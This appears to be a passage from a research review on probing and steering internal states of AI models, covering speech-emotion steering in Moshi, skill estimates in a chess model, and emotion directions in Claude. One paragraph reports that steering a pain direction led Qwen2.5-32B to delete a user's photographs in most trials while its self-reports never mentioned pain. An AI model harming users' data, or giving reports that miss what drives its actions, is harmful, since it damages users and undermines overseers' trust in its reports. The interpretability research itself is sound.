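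The result doesn't hold everywhere. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions, using a probe that could combine the states of all the reasoning tokens so far. In that test, the final answer was much easier to predict than the next candidate the model would mention, which fits Goodfire's finding that attention probes could predict final answers during reasoning. Because the model, task and probe type all changed together, the experiments don't show which of them made the difference. They also don't show when either model's answer became fixed, because the interventions the team tried failed the team's own checks.

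Another remedy is to hold A's output fixed. The researcher could play A a fast question and a slow one, then force it to give the same recorded reply to both. A's states during the reply can then differ only because of the questions. If a probe can still identify the fast question, the information came from the user's speech, not A's.

The researcher can also replay the model's own transcript without the supposed cause of the attribute. Suppose a hidden instruction tells a chatbot to be cautious, and a probe detects caution in its replies. The researcher removes the instruction and runs the same replies through the model again. If the probe scores just as well, the wording of the replies is enough to explain its success. Replaying the transcript with the instruction still in place would test nothing, because identical text produces identical activations.

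Diffusion models need a different baseline because they revise the whole output at every step. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) compares a probe on the internal states with an equally flexible probe on the model's current estimate of the finished motion. Information that both probes recover is already available in that estimate.

### States that probes can read but steering or questions don't reveal

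With a speech model, researchers can vary how the model says something while keeping its words fixed. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, studied Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli wrote recordings of actors speaking in angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral voices into Moshi's output stream. By the same-prefix argument, Moshi's states were then the ones it would have had if it had produced that speech itself. But Moshi would rarely produce such speech. A separate emotion classifier gave anger an average probability of 0.001 in Moshi's normal speech.

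Linear probes identified which of the five kinds of speech Moshi had "spoken" with about 60% accuracy on new speakers, compared with 20% for guessing. When the only options were anger, happiness and surprise, accuracy was 66–68% at the deeper two of the three layers Kuli later steered, against 33% for guessing. Kuli then computed the average difference between each emotion's states and the neutral ones, and added that difference to Moshi's states while Moshi spoke emotionally neutral sentences.

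| Emotion added | Probability of that emotion | Probability of happiness | Score of real recordings of that emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Surprise | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Happiness | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

Steering worked as intended only for sadness. Steering toward anger or surprise mostly made Moshi sound happy, and the results were similar when it answered people in its own words. Random directions of the same size changed little, so the emotion directions did affect Moshi's voice, but except for sadness, they didn't control which emotion it expressed.

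The likely reason is that these directions share a large component. When Kuli computed them separately from two halves of the speakers, the anger direction from one half had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with anger from the other half and 0.60 with surprise. A probe can separate anger from surprise without using the shared component, but adding the whole difference from neutral mostly adds that component. Removing half of it raised the anger score from 0.18 to 0.29, above happiness, but lowered the surprise score from 0.14 to 0.04. The experiment therefore shows that even if a probe can read an emotion and adding a direction affects speech, that is not enough to produce the emotion on demand. It doesn't show that Moshi fails to use information about anger.

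Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested a different output, a model's reports about its own state. Other researchers had found a direction in language models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and similar states. Ferrara added this direction while three models did neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 trials. While the model was giving its report, a linear probe could distinguish added pain from added sadness with 98–100% accuracy, averaged over the two.

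The added direction also changed the wording of the models' answers, so both the reports and the probe could have relied on that wording instead of the models' internal states. To control for this in the reports, Ferrara replayed each altered answer without the added direction and asked the same question. In the two smaller models, the original reports were hardly ever right when the replayed ones were wrong. The strongest evidence for decodability comes from a further test in which the text was identical in every condition. After a little extra training, the smaller models correctly reported the added state on every new task, which they could have done only from their internal states.

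The pain direction influenced what the models chose. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials with the pain direction and in 16–29% with the sadness direction. A test based only on the model's reports would have found no effect. But Ferrara inserted the state, so the result doesn't show how often such states occur in ordinary use or whether the models would report them.

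### Skill in a chess model and emotions in Claude

A chess-playing model's estimate of player skill, which probes could read when the model processed other people's games, also affected the model's own play. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small transformers to predict the next character in written records of 16 million human games. The records didn't include the players' ratings, but strong and weak players make different moves, so estimating a player's skill should help a model predict what comes next.

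Karvonen first fitted a probe to predict White's Elo rating, a measure of skill, between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so even a crude estimate would have been fairly close. Karvonen therefore switched to classifying players as below 1550 or above 2050. In the larger model, the probe was 90.5% accurate, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network of the same size.

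To test the effect on play, Karvonen derived skill directions from the probe's weights and from the difference between the average states in high-skill and low-skill games. The model then played 5,000 games in each condition against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, either from the normal starting position or after 20 random moves. These are the larger model's win rates:

| Starting position | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
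|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The losses after subtracting skill are weak evidence on their own, because damaging a model also makes it play worse. However, more than 98% of the model's moves remained legal. The gains are harder to explain as damage. After random moves, adding skill made the model win 2.6 times as often.

Karvonen suggests that the model treats the random moves as weak play and continues in the same style. If so, the random moves lower the model's estimate of the players' skill, the lower estimate leads it to generate worse moves, and those moves become part of its next input. In the normal starting position, there is less to gain from raising the estimate, because nothing in the game so far suggests that the players are weak.

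Even in this experiment, the size of the effect has no clear connection to the probe's scale. The model wins more often after the change, but the experiment doesn't show that adding 200 Elo points to the probe's prediction makes the model play 200 points better. It also doesn't include a score for the probe on the model's own games, where the correct label would be the model's playing strength rather than a human's rating.

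According to *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model from Anthropic. They derived each direction from stories the model had written about that emotion. Steering along these directions, which came from fictional characters' emotions, changed the model's own behavior.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* offers another interpretation. People describe situations in emotional terms, so a direction computed from stories about fear may partly represent danger, pressure or the lack of good options. Steering along that direction could then change the model's behavior by changing how the model represents its situation, even if nothing in the model functions like fear. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the stories' settings may have influenced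 their directions. The steering results fit both interpretations. To tell them apart, researchers would need stories that vary emotion and situation independently.
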